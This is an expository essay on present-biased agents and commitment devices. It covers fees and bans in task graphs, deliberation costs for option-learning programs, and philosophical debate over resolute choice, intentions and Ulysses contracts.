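Kleinberg and Oren considered designers who delete parts of the graph, which amounts to a ban. In their example, a student has to complete two projects in a three-week course. A week with no project takes an effort of 1, a week with one takes 4, and a week with both takes 9. She counts future efforts and rewards at half their value, so passing, which is worth 16 to her, counts as 8. In the second week, doing one project now and one later looks like 4 plus half of 4, or 6, while leaving both to the end looks like 1 plus half of 9, or 5.5, so she leaves both. In the last week, the effort of 9 exceeds the 8 she counts for passing, and she drops out. Requiring the first project by the end of the second week would prevent this, as would a late fee of 0.5.

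A fee larger than the reward can always replace a ban. Albers and Kraft (2017), in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, prove that fees can also do better than bans. With fees, the reward needed to get an agent to the goal can be almost as low as beta times the reward needed with the best set of bans.

The reason is that a naive agent may keep going because of an option she will never use. A ban removes the option altogether, while a small fee can put her off using it today and still leave it attractive for tomorrow. With a beta of one half, their example works out like this:

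- A project consists of 1,600 tiny steps that take 8 hours in all. At any point the agent can switch to an alternative that needs no effort now and 2 hours of work later. Finishing either way is worth 2.5 hours to her, which she counts as 1.25.
- With no fee, she switches immediately, finds 2 hours too much for the reward, and quits.
- With a fee of 0.1 for switching, doing so now looks like 1.1. Doing one more tiny step and then switching looks like about 1.06, because half of the fee disappears. So she does one more step, and at the next node she reasons the same way.

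She finishes the project, whereas with bans alone she would finish only if the reward were at least 4. But she has worked 8 hours for something worth 2.5 to her, and without the fee she would have lost nothing. Albers and Kraft judge a scheme by how small a reward the designer can offer, and they note that the designer may be benevolent or self-serving. A person who designs her own fees should care about her total effort instead.

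### How hard it is to find the best scheme

Finding the best fees or bans is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (2016) showed that, for bans, it is NP-hard even to get within a factor of $\sqrt{n}/3$ of the smallest sufficient reward, where $n$ is the number of nodes. With 900 nodes, that factor is 10. For fees, Albers and Kraft found a fast method that never needs more than twice the smallest sufficient reward, though getting within about 8 per cent of that minimum is NP-hard.

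The difficulty with fees lies in choosing the route. Once the designer has chosen one, setting the fees is easy:

1. Start at the last decision before the goal and work backwards.
2. At each node, compare how the next step on the route looks to the agent with how each way of leaving it looks.
3. Charge for each exit just enough to make it look slightly worse than staying.

The order matters because a naive agent may plan to take a later exit, and a fee on that exit makes the whole route look longer from earlier nodes. Albers and Kraft prove that the reward needs to be only slightly larger with these fees than with the best possible fees for the same route. The agent never pays the fees because she never leaves the route.

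Sometimes the designer also cares which steps the agent completes. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a team leader who needs an engineer to carry out a full evaluation before releasing a product. The leader can delete edges or add new ones, such as an easier way into the evaluation. Finding the smallest set of changes is NP-hard even when the graph is almost a tree, but it becomes manageable if the graph's routes also have only a few different total costs.

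### When the designer doesn't know beta

All these fees depend on beta, which a designer rarely knows exactly. In *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017), Albers and Kraft show how much a small difference in beta can matter. In their example, two runners train for two weeks before a race. An easy workout takes an effort of 1 in either week. A hard one takes 3 in the first week and 9 in the second. The race takes an effort of 13 after two easy workouts, 1 after two hard ones, and 16 after one of each.

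Suppose Alice has a beta of 0.49 and Bob 0.51, so Bob is slightly less biased. In the first week, Alice narrowly prefers the easy programme, with a perceived effort of 7.86 against 7.90 for the hard one, and she keeps to it for a total effort of 15. Bob narrowly prefers the hard programme, at 8.10 against 8.14. In the second week, he perceives another hard workout as 9.51 and an easy one as 9.16, so he switches to the easy one. His total effort would be 20 if he ran the race, but with a reward of 27 he quits before it and does worse than Alice.

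A penalty of 0.5 for changing from hard to easy keeps Bob on the hard programme, which takes the least total effort (13). The penalty doesn't affect Alice, who does an easy workout in the same week but didn't switch to it from a hard one. It is therefore a switching cost in the strict sense. A graph can express it because each node records what the agent has done so far.

In general, fees that work for every beta in a range need at most twice the reward that the most demanding single beta would need. If an agent's beta can also change from one step to the next, the bound rises from twice that reward to 1 plus the ratio of the largest beta to the smallest, times that reward. For betas between 0.4 and 0.8, the bound is three times that reward. Albers and Kraft found no way to keep the factor from growing with the ratio, and gave examples in which it is close to half the ratio.

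### Agents who foresee their own bias

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent's total effort is at most $1/\beta$ times the minimum, however large the graph. With a beta of one half, her effort is at most twice the minimum. If she underestimates her bias even slightly, her effort can be exponentially larger than the minimum, as a naive agent's can. If she overestimates it, the bound only becomes somewhat looser.

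She also never starts a task that she will later abandon. But she can react to rewards in odd ways, as shown by the example of the report, where the reward is measured in hours of effort.

| Reward | Naive, no fee | Sophisticated, no fee | Either type, with a fee of 0.5 for going to bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | takes notes, goes to bed, gives up | writes tonight, 6 hours | writes tonight, 6 hours |
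| 10 | writes tomorrow, 8 hours | never starts | writes tonight, 6 hours |
| 11 | writes tomorrow, 8 hours | writes tomorrow, 8 hours | writes tonight, 6 hours |

When the reward is 9, the sophisticated woman knows that tomorrow she would refuse to work 5 hours for it, so she writes tonight to avoid losing it. When the reward is 10, she would be barely willing to do the work tomorrow, so she would go to bed. She foresees this at the start and does not begin, because a total that looks like 5.5 is too much for a reward she counts as 5. With the higher reward, she can go to bed without losing it, so the threat that kept her working is gone, much as the runner's deposit made it safe to miss a run. The fee works at all three rewards.

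Bans are easier to design when the agent is sophisticated. She isn't motivated by options she won't use, so the designer can remove every route except one. Kleinberg and colleagues give a fast method for finding the route that needs the smallest reward.

When the task is to collect rewards rather than do work, foresight can reduce what an agent collects. A naive agent always collects at least beta times the maximum. A sophisticated one may collect an exponentially small share, because she fears she would later take a slightly larger reward too soon, and so takes a small one at once. The woman who opened her wine in the first week did the same. Deleting one well-chosen edge can sometimes make the sophisticated agent wait for the largest reward.

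### Charging a learning program for changing course

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and rewarding good results. Many such programs learn options, which are extended courses of action such as going to a particular door. Each option has its own rules for acting and a probability of ending in each situation. When an option ends, the program chooses again. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that a program can always achieve the best possible behaviour by choosing single steps, but finding that behaviour may take far too long. Using options usually makes learning faster but sacrifices some performance.

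If a program also has to learn when its options should end, it often learns to end them at every step. A program that always picks the best option loses nothing by choosing again, since it can pick the same one, and so its training gives it no reason to carry on. In 2017, Harb, Bacon and colleagues, in *When Waiting is not an Option*, added a charge $\eta$ for ending an option, which they called a deliberation cost. They justified it by the computing time that a fresh choice takes. The average charge per step is

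$$\frac{\eta}{d}=(1-\gamma\kappa)\,\eta,$$

where $\kappa$ is the probability that the option continues at each step, $\gamma$ is the discount for one step's delay, and $d$ is the option's expected length, with later steps discounted. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, an option that always ends after one step costs the full $\eta$ per step, while one that continues with a probability of 90 per cent costs only about 0.11 of it. Longer options are therefore cheaper.

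To see when an option should end, let $A$ be the value of continuing it minus the value of choosing again. Training makes the option less likely to end wherever $A+\eta$ is positive and more likely to end wherever it is negative. So the program learns to stop only if choosing again is better by more than $\eta$. The student with the maths tutor followed the same rule when she compared her switching gain with her switching cost. (The program pays even if it then picks the same option again, whereas she paid only for a change.)

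Harb and colleagues tested the charge on four Atari games. These are the final scores for a version that ignores future charges when it learns when to stop:

| Charge | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

Options soon lasted a single step without a charge. When a charge was added, options in Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, ended mostly at intersections. The middle charge did best in all four games, but this is weak evidence for any particular size. In a version that did take future charges into account, scores rose and fell erratically as the charge increased. The effect of a given charge also depends on how large the game's rewards are.

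Later researchers have tried to replace the fixed charge. Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, used a charge that shrinks the longer an option lasts, which penalises short options most. *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* works out how often options should end, given the charge and the errors in the program's model of its surroundings. In one of its two settings, the program observes an outside influence only when an option ends, so its information about that influence goes out of date while the option runs.

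### A charge that follows the value gap

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, based the charge on what the program would lose by changing:

$$\max\{0,\ \text{value of the current option} - \text{value of the best alternative}\}$$

If the current option is worth 10 and the best alternative 7, the charge is 3, and it falls to zero if the alternative is worth 10 or more. The program can't learn the charge by maximising its reward after charges, because it would set every charge to zero. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train the program separately to predict the value gap.

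They first compared methods in Four Rooms, a grid of rooms joined by doors, with ten training runs for each method. Every method always reached the goal.

| Charge | Steps to the goal | Average length of an option, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Shrinks as the option lasts | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Value gap | 19.1 | 3.0 |

The method with by far the longest options also took by far the longest routes, so persistence was useful only up to a point.

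In Pinball, a program steers a ball around obstacles to a target. After 250 rounds, the researchers moved either the target or the obstacles. The table shows how often the ball reached the target.

| Rounds | Fixed charge | Shrinking charge | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 250, original layout | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| First ten after the target moved | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| First ten after the obstacles moved | 87% | 74% | 100% |

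Results varied greatly between runs. After the target moved, the standard deviation was 27 percentage points for the value gap and 38 for the fixed charge, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The method also depends on good value estimates, and the charge will be out of date if they are.

These experiments provide evidence about persistence but don't test commitment against changing preferences. The program's objective is to maximize reward throughout. When the target moves, the program's old value estimates become wrong and it has to learn new ones, which is closer to hearing that a deadline has moved than to being tempted. In a stable environment, a fixed charge for switching prevents needless switches when two options are nearly equal or when small estimation errors keep changing which one looks better. Moving the target also rewards the program for abandoning its old course quickly,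 which a precommitment device is supposed to prevent.

The value-gap charge would be useless to the student who booked a maths tutor. On Monday, when she prefers the tutor by 4, the charge for changing would be 4. By Saturday she prefers the boat trip by 5, so the charge would have fallen to zero, and she would go on the trip.

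## Whether a rational agent needs the cost, and whether it may bind its later self

Every agent so far has weighed the gain from changing course against the cost. Someone who could keep to a plan just because she had adopted it would not need the cost. Edward McClennen thought that rational agents can do this, which would mean that people who use commitment devices often take on a cost they do not need. His critics reply that it is irrational to follow a plan one no longer prefers. There is also a dispute about whether an earlier self that can bind a later one has the right to do so.

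### The case for doing without

DesRoches (2020), in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, works through McClennen's argument with the example of Joe, who is committed to eating healthily and is about to enter a cafeteria that sells fruit and cake. Joe expects the cake to tempt him. If he is sophisticated, he drinks a litre of water first to weaken the craving, then picks the fruit and puts up with the discomfort. If he is resolute, he just walks in and picks the fruit. The argument has four premises:

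1. Joe gets the fruit either way, but only the sophisticated Joe has to drink the water.
2. He would rather have the fruit without the water, both before he goes in and while he is looking at the cake.
3. He is able to keep to his plan without the water.
4. It is rational to choose resolutely if this leaves him better off, by his preferences at every point, than he would otherwise be.

So Joe should be resolute. *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen, 1993) similarly argues that the standard theory of rational choice leaves people with a second-best outcome when they would all benefit from following shared rules.

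A lot depends on what the agent would do if she were not resolute. The student who preferred a maths tutor on Monday and a boat trip on Saturday had at least four possibilities:

| What she does | Worth by Monday's values | Worth by Saturday's values |
|---|---|---|
| Books the tutor and resolutely goes | 10 | 4 |
| Sets up a switching cost of 5 for nothing and books the tutor | 10 | 4 |
| Pays 1 to set up the same switching cost and books the tutor | 9 | 3 |
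| Uses no device and books the boat | 6 | 9 |

Being resolute is better for both selves than paying 1 for the device. But it is worse for the Saturday self than booking the boat, so McClennen's argument doesn't apply if the student would otherwise have booked it. The argument does apply to the social-media user, because without a device she never logs on, and both of her selves would rather have five minutes online than none.

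The second row weakens the objection that switching costs are wasteful. A switching cost that works deters the student from switching, so she never incurs it. If she can also set it up for nothing, she does exactly as well as a resolute student. But the cost might keep her with a bad tutor, whereas a resolute student could drop her plan if she learned that he was bad.

But resolve can fail. Suppose the student keeps her resolution with probability $q$ and otherwise changes to the boat for free. By Monday's values, her expected payoff is $10q+6(1-q)$. The device that costs 1 leaves her with 9 for certain, so she should buy it unless $q$ is above $3/4$.

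Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that if a rational agent can be resolute, taking on a cost to precommit may be "needlessly roundabout" and useful only to make up for irrational irresoluteness. Most people are irresolute often enough for that use to matter. Andreou adds that suitable devices can be hard to find and that a persistent procrastinator may put off setting one up. People who never bind themselves may therefore still care about their plans.

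### Choosing against one's preferences

The social theorist Jon Elster rejected the third premise. According to *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007), Elster held that an agent prefers one thing to another if and only if she chooses it when offered both. By this definition, nobody can choose against her preferences. If the student goes to the tutor on Saturday, she must have preferred the tutor. If she prefers the boat, only a device will stop her from choosing it.

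Verbeek follows the economist Amartya Sen in rejecting the definition. If a preference is a judgment about which option is better, the student can judge the boat better and still go to the tutor. Andreou also takes preferences to be comparative evaluations, and notes that people sometimes act from habit or follow through on an earlier plan without reconsidering it. Their choices then needn't reveal what they prefer.

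But even if the student can go to the tutor, it isn't clear why she should. On Saturday she is choosing between the tutor, worth 4 to her, and the boat, worth 9, rather than between a free resolution and a device that costs 1. McClennen answers that her selves are like two people who both gain by cooperating. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, tests this comparison against an example from David Hume.

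Two farmers, A and B, each need help with the harvest, and A's field ripens first. Both would rather help each other than harvest alone, but each would most like to get help without giving any. Once B has helped, A has nothing to gain by helping B. B foresees this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone. If A could commit himself to returning the favour, both would be better off.

Thoma considers two ways of applying this to one person:

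- If the student's selves are separate agents, the Saturday self never agreed to anything. Her position is like that of a farmer who comes back from a break to find that his neighbour has finished his harvest unasked. He might think it nice to return the favour, but unless he cares about being nice, it doesn't serve his ends.
- If they are one agent, she has changed her mind. The farmer's position would be similar if he had promised to help and his neighbour then decided that he would rather work alone. It would be bizarre to insist on helping him.

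McClennen's view requires a person's earlier and later selves to be united enough that the later one regards the resolution as her own, but separate enough that her new preferences don't simply replace the old ones. Thoma doubts that any account of selves can meet both conditions.

### Plans the later self still endorses

David Gauthier defended resolutions by evaluating ways of deliberating instead of single actions. Farmer A does better if he is the kind of person who keeps his word, because B will then help him. Gauthier concluded that it is rational for A to keep his word even when doing so, taken by itself, goes against A's preferences.

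Before acting on an assurance or a resolution, a person who follows Gauthier's procedure compares how well she will do if she keeps it with how well she would have done if she had never made it. She is free to drop it only if keeping it is worse. At 1:05 the social-media user knows that without her resolution she would not have logged on. Even now she prefers five minutes to none, so she logs off.

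The student gets a stranger answer, because what she should do on Saturday depends on whether she could have bought the device on Monday, even though she didn't buy it. It is hard to see why that should matter to her by then. If no device was available, then without a resolution she would have booked the boat. By her Saturday values that would have been better than the tutor, so she is free to go. If she could have bought the device for 1, then without a resolution she would have bought it and would now be with the tutor, with a result worth 3 to her. Keeping the resolution is worth 4, so she has to keep it.

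Thoma's objection is more general. The farmers' preferences stay the same throughout, so we can say which way of deliberating serves them best. The social-media user's preferences change, and by her preferences at 1:05 she would do better with a way of deliberating that let her stay online for thirty minutes. Gauthier's procedure is therefore best only by her preferences at 1pm.

In 1997 Gauthier proposed a different procedure for temptation. A person who wants to stay online today may still want to log off after five minutes tomorrow, and Gauthier thought she should act today on the preferences she has about such cases when they are distant. Thoma replies that the person would do better still by making an exception for today. She has a reason to treat today like other days only if she wants to be consistent, or if giving in today would make her give in tomorrow. In the second case she is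 following a personal rule, and a lapse has a real cost.

The farmers' problem also arises when AI agents make agreements in ordinary language. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent that can stick to its plans does best by planning to keep a contract if the other side can see the plan and would refuse to deal with a cheat. They also prove that outside incentives may still be needed when the cheating is mild enough that the other side would sign anyway.

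### Leaving the question closed

Michael Bratman argues that people make plans because they have little time and make mistakes. Plans settle some questions in advance and rule out options that conflict with them. A plan is useful only if the person who made it doesn't keep reopening it, so she should reconsider only when she learns something new.

Verbeek applies this to a modern Ulysses, who is walking home to Penelope for dinner and will pass a bar called the Sirens. He knows that he will want to join his friends when they call to him, and he decides beforehand to wave and walk on. When they call, he does want to join them, but he expected this, so he has learned nothing that would justify reconsidering. Even if the change in his preferences had surprised him, reconsidering would mean deciding on the spot, with a considerable risk of getting it wrong, and Verbeek thinks this is also a reason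 to stick with the earlier decision.

The philosopher Richard Holton has a similar view of resolutions, which he describes as intentions people form to withstand later desires. He thinks it can be rational not to reconsider a resolution, even if reconsidering it would lead one to drop it.

Verbeek argues that Ulysses should decide by the preferences he has before he reaches the bar, because he has reason to distrust his judgment once he is there. Verbeek contrasts Ulysses with Mark, an eleven-year-old boy who finds girls "totally yucky" and has noticed that older boys do not. Mark also expects his preferences to change, but he has no reason to think he will judge badly at sixteen. What is good for him will have changed by then, so he shouldn't plan to avoid girls for life.

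Verbeek therefore distinguishes three situations. An agent who trusts his later judgment, like Mark, needs no commitment. One who expects his judgment to be clouded should decide in advance. One who also expects to break that decision should make breaking it harder or impossible, for example by taking another route home. On this view, an agent needs a switching cost only if he expects not to stick to his decision without one.

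An intention protects the student only while she doesn't reconsider it. If her friends come to the door and ask whether she is sure, she may find herself comparing 9 with 4 before she can stop. Bratman and Holton can say that she shouldn't have started reconsidering, but it is less clear what she should do now. A switching cost is useful here because it changes the comparison to 4 against 4. It does little for a student who rushes to the harbour without thinking of the fee, whereas a well-established intention might keep her from setting off. A person who isn't sure which mistake she is prone to has some reason to use both.

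### Whether an intention is a kind of switching cost

Scott Shapiro has argued that a genuine decision removes the alternative. On his view, once Ulysses has decided to go home, he can no longer enter the bar, as if his decision had attached an infinite cost to entering. Verbeek objects that deciding would then always prevent weakness of will. If Ulysses ended up in the bar, that would mean he had never really decided to go home, so nobody could criticize him for breaking his decision.

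John Broome gives decisions a much smaller role. In his view, a person who has decided to go home must either go home or give up the decision, but deciding gives her no reason to go home. Verbeek thinks this requirement is too weak, because Ulysses could meet it by changing his mind at the door of the bar.

A worry about "bootstrapping" underlies this disagreement. If deciding to do something gave people a reason to do it, they could apparently make any foolish action more reasonable just by deciding on it. Verbeek accepts that decisions sometimes create reasons, as when a mother has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to give it to Jane if a coin lands tails and to Peter if it lands heads. When it lands tails, fairness requires her to give it to Jane, though only her decision linked Jane to tails.

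The example is convincing, but it doesn't help the student much. The mother had no reason to favour either child, so her decision only had to break a tie, and it created a reason of fairness between two people. The student's decision would have to outweigh a gain of 5, and nobody else has a claim on how she spends her Saturday.

Govert den Hartogh compares an earlier decision to a doctor's orders. A patient follows the orders because the doctor is better placed to judge, and stops following them if she has reason to doubt this. If den Hartogh is right, an intention differs from a switching cost in how it responds to temptation. If the boat trip is worth 20 to the student on Saturday instead of 9, a switching cost of 5 will no longer keep her from going. The authority of Monday's decision depends on whether she judged better on Monday than she does now, not on how much she wants to go. It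 can also disappear even if the temptation stays the same, for instance if she learns that she was ill and confused when she made the booking.

Forming an intention can create a switching cost. The student may have told her parents about the tutor and be embarrassed to cancel, or she may think less of her own willpower if she does. Regret over the boat trip is a switching cost if she would feel it only because she had resolved not to go. If she would regret the trip whatever she had planned, the regret is part of what the trip is worth to her.

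### Which preferences set the standard

Thoma thinks the puzzle arises because both sides assume, usually without saying so, that acting rationally means satisfying the preferences one has at the time. If that assumption is right, resisting temptation is irrational, at least until someone finds a better argument than McClennen's or Gauthier's.

The alternative is that preferences summarize a person's underlying desires, sometimes badly. On Saturday the student may care as much as before about passing maths but have lost sight of it because her friends are waiting. Going to the tutor is then the best choice by her own standard, and she should go for that reason. She still has to get herself to go, and a switching cost may help.

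If her underlying desires have changed as well, all the objections to McClennen and Gauthier return. Thoma adds an unusual third case, in which a person's desires fit several rankings equally well. Suppose that either the social-media user's 1pm ranking or her 1:05 ranking would fairly summarize what she cares about. On both rankings, five minutes online is better than never logging on. She then has a reason to stick to one ranking, because she would lose something she wants on both if she shifted between them.

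Thoma mentions an example of Andreou's that suggests a preference that soon passes can still be a good summary of what a person cares about. A woman makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her wish for pain relief will pass, but it may well reflect what she cares about better than the resolution did. If so, a penalty for changing her mind would hold her to a mistake.

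### One contract and two later selves

These disagreements about rationality raise the question of whether an agent has the authority to bind its later self. Suppose a vegetarian moves to a country where nearly everyone eats meat. She knows that newcomers usually come to share the local attitude, and she doesn't want to. So she leaves $5,000 with a lawyer, who will give it to a charity if she eats meat in the next ten years.

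Four years later she might want to eat meat for different reasons. Perhaps she smells bacon one morning and badly wants some, though she would regret it by lunchtime. Or perhaps she has gradually stopped minding about eating animals. She has thought about it calmly, learned nothing new about them, and doesn't expect to change back. The $5,000 deters her equally in both cases.

The bacon is an ordinary temptation, and most of these philosophers would want her to resist it. Their arguments support the contract much less if she sincerely rejects the plan.

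A strictly resolute chooser would have to stay vegetarian because she had planned to. Pettigrew objects that such a person could never rationally form new preferences and act on them, since a plan for her whole life would bind her from the day she made it. He sees no reason to give "the dead hand of the past" that much control.

McClennen's own condition is less strict, because it requires the plan to benefit the later self too. Without the plan the woman would now be eating meat, which she would prefer, so the plan fails the condition. But suppose her earlier self would otherwise have paid the lawyer $200 to draw up the contract. Both selves would rather be vegetarian without the fee than with it, so the plan now meets the condition and she should keep to her resolution. An earlier self that could bind her for a fee could therefore demand obedience without paying it. That seems a poor basis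 for authority, and Gauthier's two questions lead to the same result.

Verbeek thinks it matters whether she had reason to distrust her later judgment. She had reason to if she has merely given in to pressure from colleagues who laugh at her lunch. But if she has changed as Mark will, she had no reason to bind herself. Thoma would ask whether she still cares about animals underneath. A wish for bacon that passes by lunchtime suggests that she does, while four years of growing indifference suggest that she doesn't.

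Pettigrew points out that asking her which preferences she would prefer to have often doesn't solve the problem, because those higher-order preferences can change too. When she moved, she wanted to go on caring about animals, but now that she cares less, she is probably content with that.

### Weighing all the selves

Pettigrew's own proposal gives no self complete authority. Whoever has to decide should take a weighted average of how much the past, present and future selves value each outcome. Suppose that the woman's earlier selves valued staying vegetarian at 10 and eating meat at 2, and that her present and future selves value them at 4 and 7. If her earlier selves get a total weight of $w$, she should stay vegetarian when

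$$10w+4(1-w) \ge 2w+7(1-w),$$

which holds when $w$ is at least 3/11, or about 27 per cent. She can therefore be right to keep to a plan that she now rejects, if her earlier selves cared much more about it than she cares about dropping it.

We can use the same numbers for the bacon example. The earlier selves and the lunchtime self value staying vegetarian at 10 and eating the bacon at 2, while the breakfast self values them at 4 and 7. If the breakfast self gets a tenth of the weight, staying vegetarian wins by 9.4 to 2.5. It would lose only if the breakfast self got more than 8/11 of the weight.

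So the proposal can explain why most people side against temptation but hesitate over lasting changes, provided that short-lived selves get little weight. But the explanation then depends mostly on the weights, and Pettigrew leaves open whether the deciding self should count for more than the others and whether past selves must count at all. In a 2019 book he suggests giving more weight to selves that share more of the present self's values. That would reduce the earlier vegetarian's influence just when the earlier and present selves disagree most. Averaging also requires the comparison between selves that Strotz thought so difficult.

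Even if Pettigrew is right about what the woman should do, she may not do it. The breakfast self would have to act on an average that she doesn't feel, which is as difficult as keeping a resolution, so she may still need the $5,000 at stake.

Pettigrew also worries about autonomy, roughly a person's ability to direct her own life. Many philosophers think that taking away someone's options reduces her autonomy, particularly if she would have chosen those options. If each self has its own claim to autonomy, binding a later self reduces that self's autonomy. If the claim belongs to the whole person, she may count as more autonomous for having bound herself, because she has directed her life in a way she largely endorses. Pettigrew doesn't settle which view is right.

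A small switching cost is less objectionable than a ban because it leaves the option open. But if the woman could never raise the money, the contract would restrict her as much as a ban.

The later self's approval is not enough either. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child. He comes to love the child and is glad of what the government did, but the government still seems to have violated his autonomy. Similarly, ten years under the contract might make the woman glad that she had stayed vegetarian. Her gladness would be weak evidence that her earlier self had the right to hold her to the contract, because the contract would have helped to make her glad.

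### When someone else has to enforce the earlier will

The question is more serious when keeping to the plan means overruling someone who now refuses. In a Ulysses contract, a person asks someone else to hold her to her present intentions later, even if she then withdraws her consent. For example, a psychiatric patient might ask her doctors to treat her during her next episode even if she refuses treatment at the time.

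*Binding the Self* (2023) proposes that in such contracts the earlier will has authority only insofar as it expresses the values the person still holds, and does so better than her later will. Being earlier does not in itself give it authority. If the vegetarian had asked a friend to take the bacon off her plate, the friend could justify this by values that she still holds. Once she has stopped caring about animals, the friend no longer has that justification and should let her eat.

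*Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* defends the contracts for people with severe episodic illness who have relapsed before. One of its arguments is that competence comes in degrees, so a patient may be competent enough to refuse treatment by the usual standard but less competent than she was when she signed. This is a reason to follow the earlier self's decision even if the later self is competent, but it doesn't apply to the woman who has calmly changed her mind about meat.

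In *Making a Clean Break* (2008), Andreou argues that Ulysses contracts have an important place in dealing with some kinds of addiction, depending on how the addict's preferences are structured. Her later book describes one structure that suits these contracts particularly well, in which each self wants to reach a long-term goal but would like the other selves to do the work.

For example, a woman can spend a little money each day on a pleasure worth 2, or save it and add 3 to the comfort of her retirement. With a beta of one half, she values today's pleasure at 2 and the added comfort at 1.5, so she spends. For any later day, she values the pleasure at 1 and the comfort at 1.5, so she wants her later self to save. Except in the last two days before she retires, she would rather save every day from now on than never save.

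A contract that makes her save every day therefore gives almost every self something she wants both when she signs and later. Justifying it doesn't require ranking the earlier self above the later ones, so it is easier to defend than a contract that simply favours whoever signed first. The vegetarian who smells bacon is in much the same position if she still wants to be a vegetarian but thinks that one breakfast makes no difference. If she no longer wants to be one, the contract doesn't serve a goal that she shares with her earlier self.

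Whoever enforces the contract may struggle to tell temptation from a real change of values, because a tempted person may sincerely say that her values have changed. A notice period would help. If the lawyer kept the contract in force for three months after the woman asked for her $5,000 back, and only then returned it, she could not get out of the contract for one breakfast, but she could if she had really stopped caring. This works only if temptations are shorter than the notice period. A patient whose manic episode lasts half a year could give notice in the first week and be free of her contract while still ill.
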